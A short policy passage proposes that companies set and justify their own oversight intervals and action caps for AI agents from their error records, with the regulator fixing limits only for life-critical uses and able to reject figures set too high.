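An agency would struggle to set oversight intervals and action caps for every kind of agent. It would be better to make each company choose them for each of its agents and justify them with its own records of errors and losses, much as brokers set their own trading limits. The agency could set fixed numbers only for a few uses where a mistake could kill people or cut off essential services. It would also need the power to reject a company's figures, because a company could otherwise choose a cap so high that its agent never reached it.
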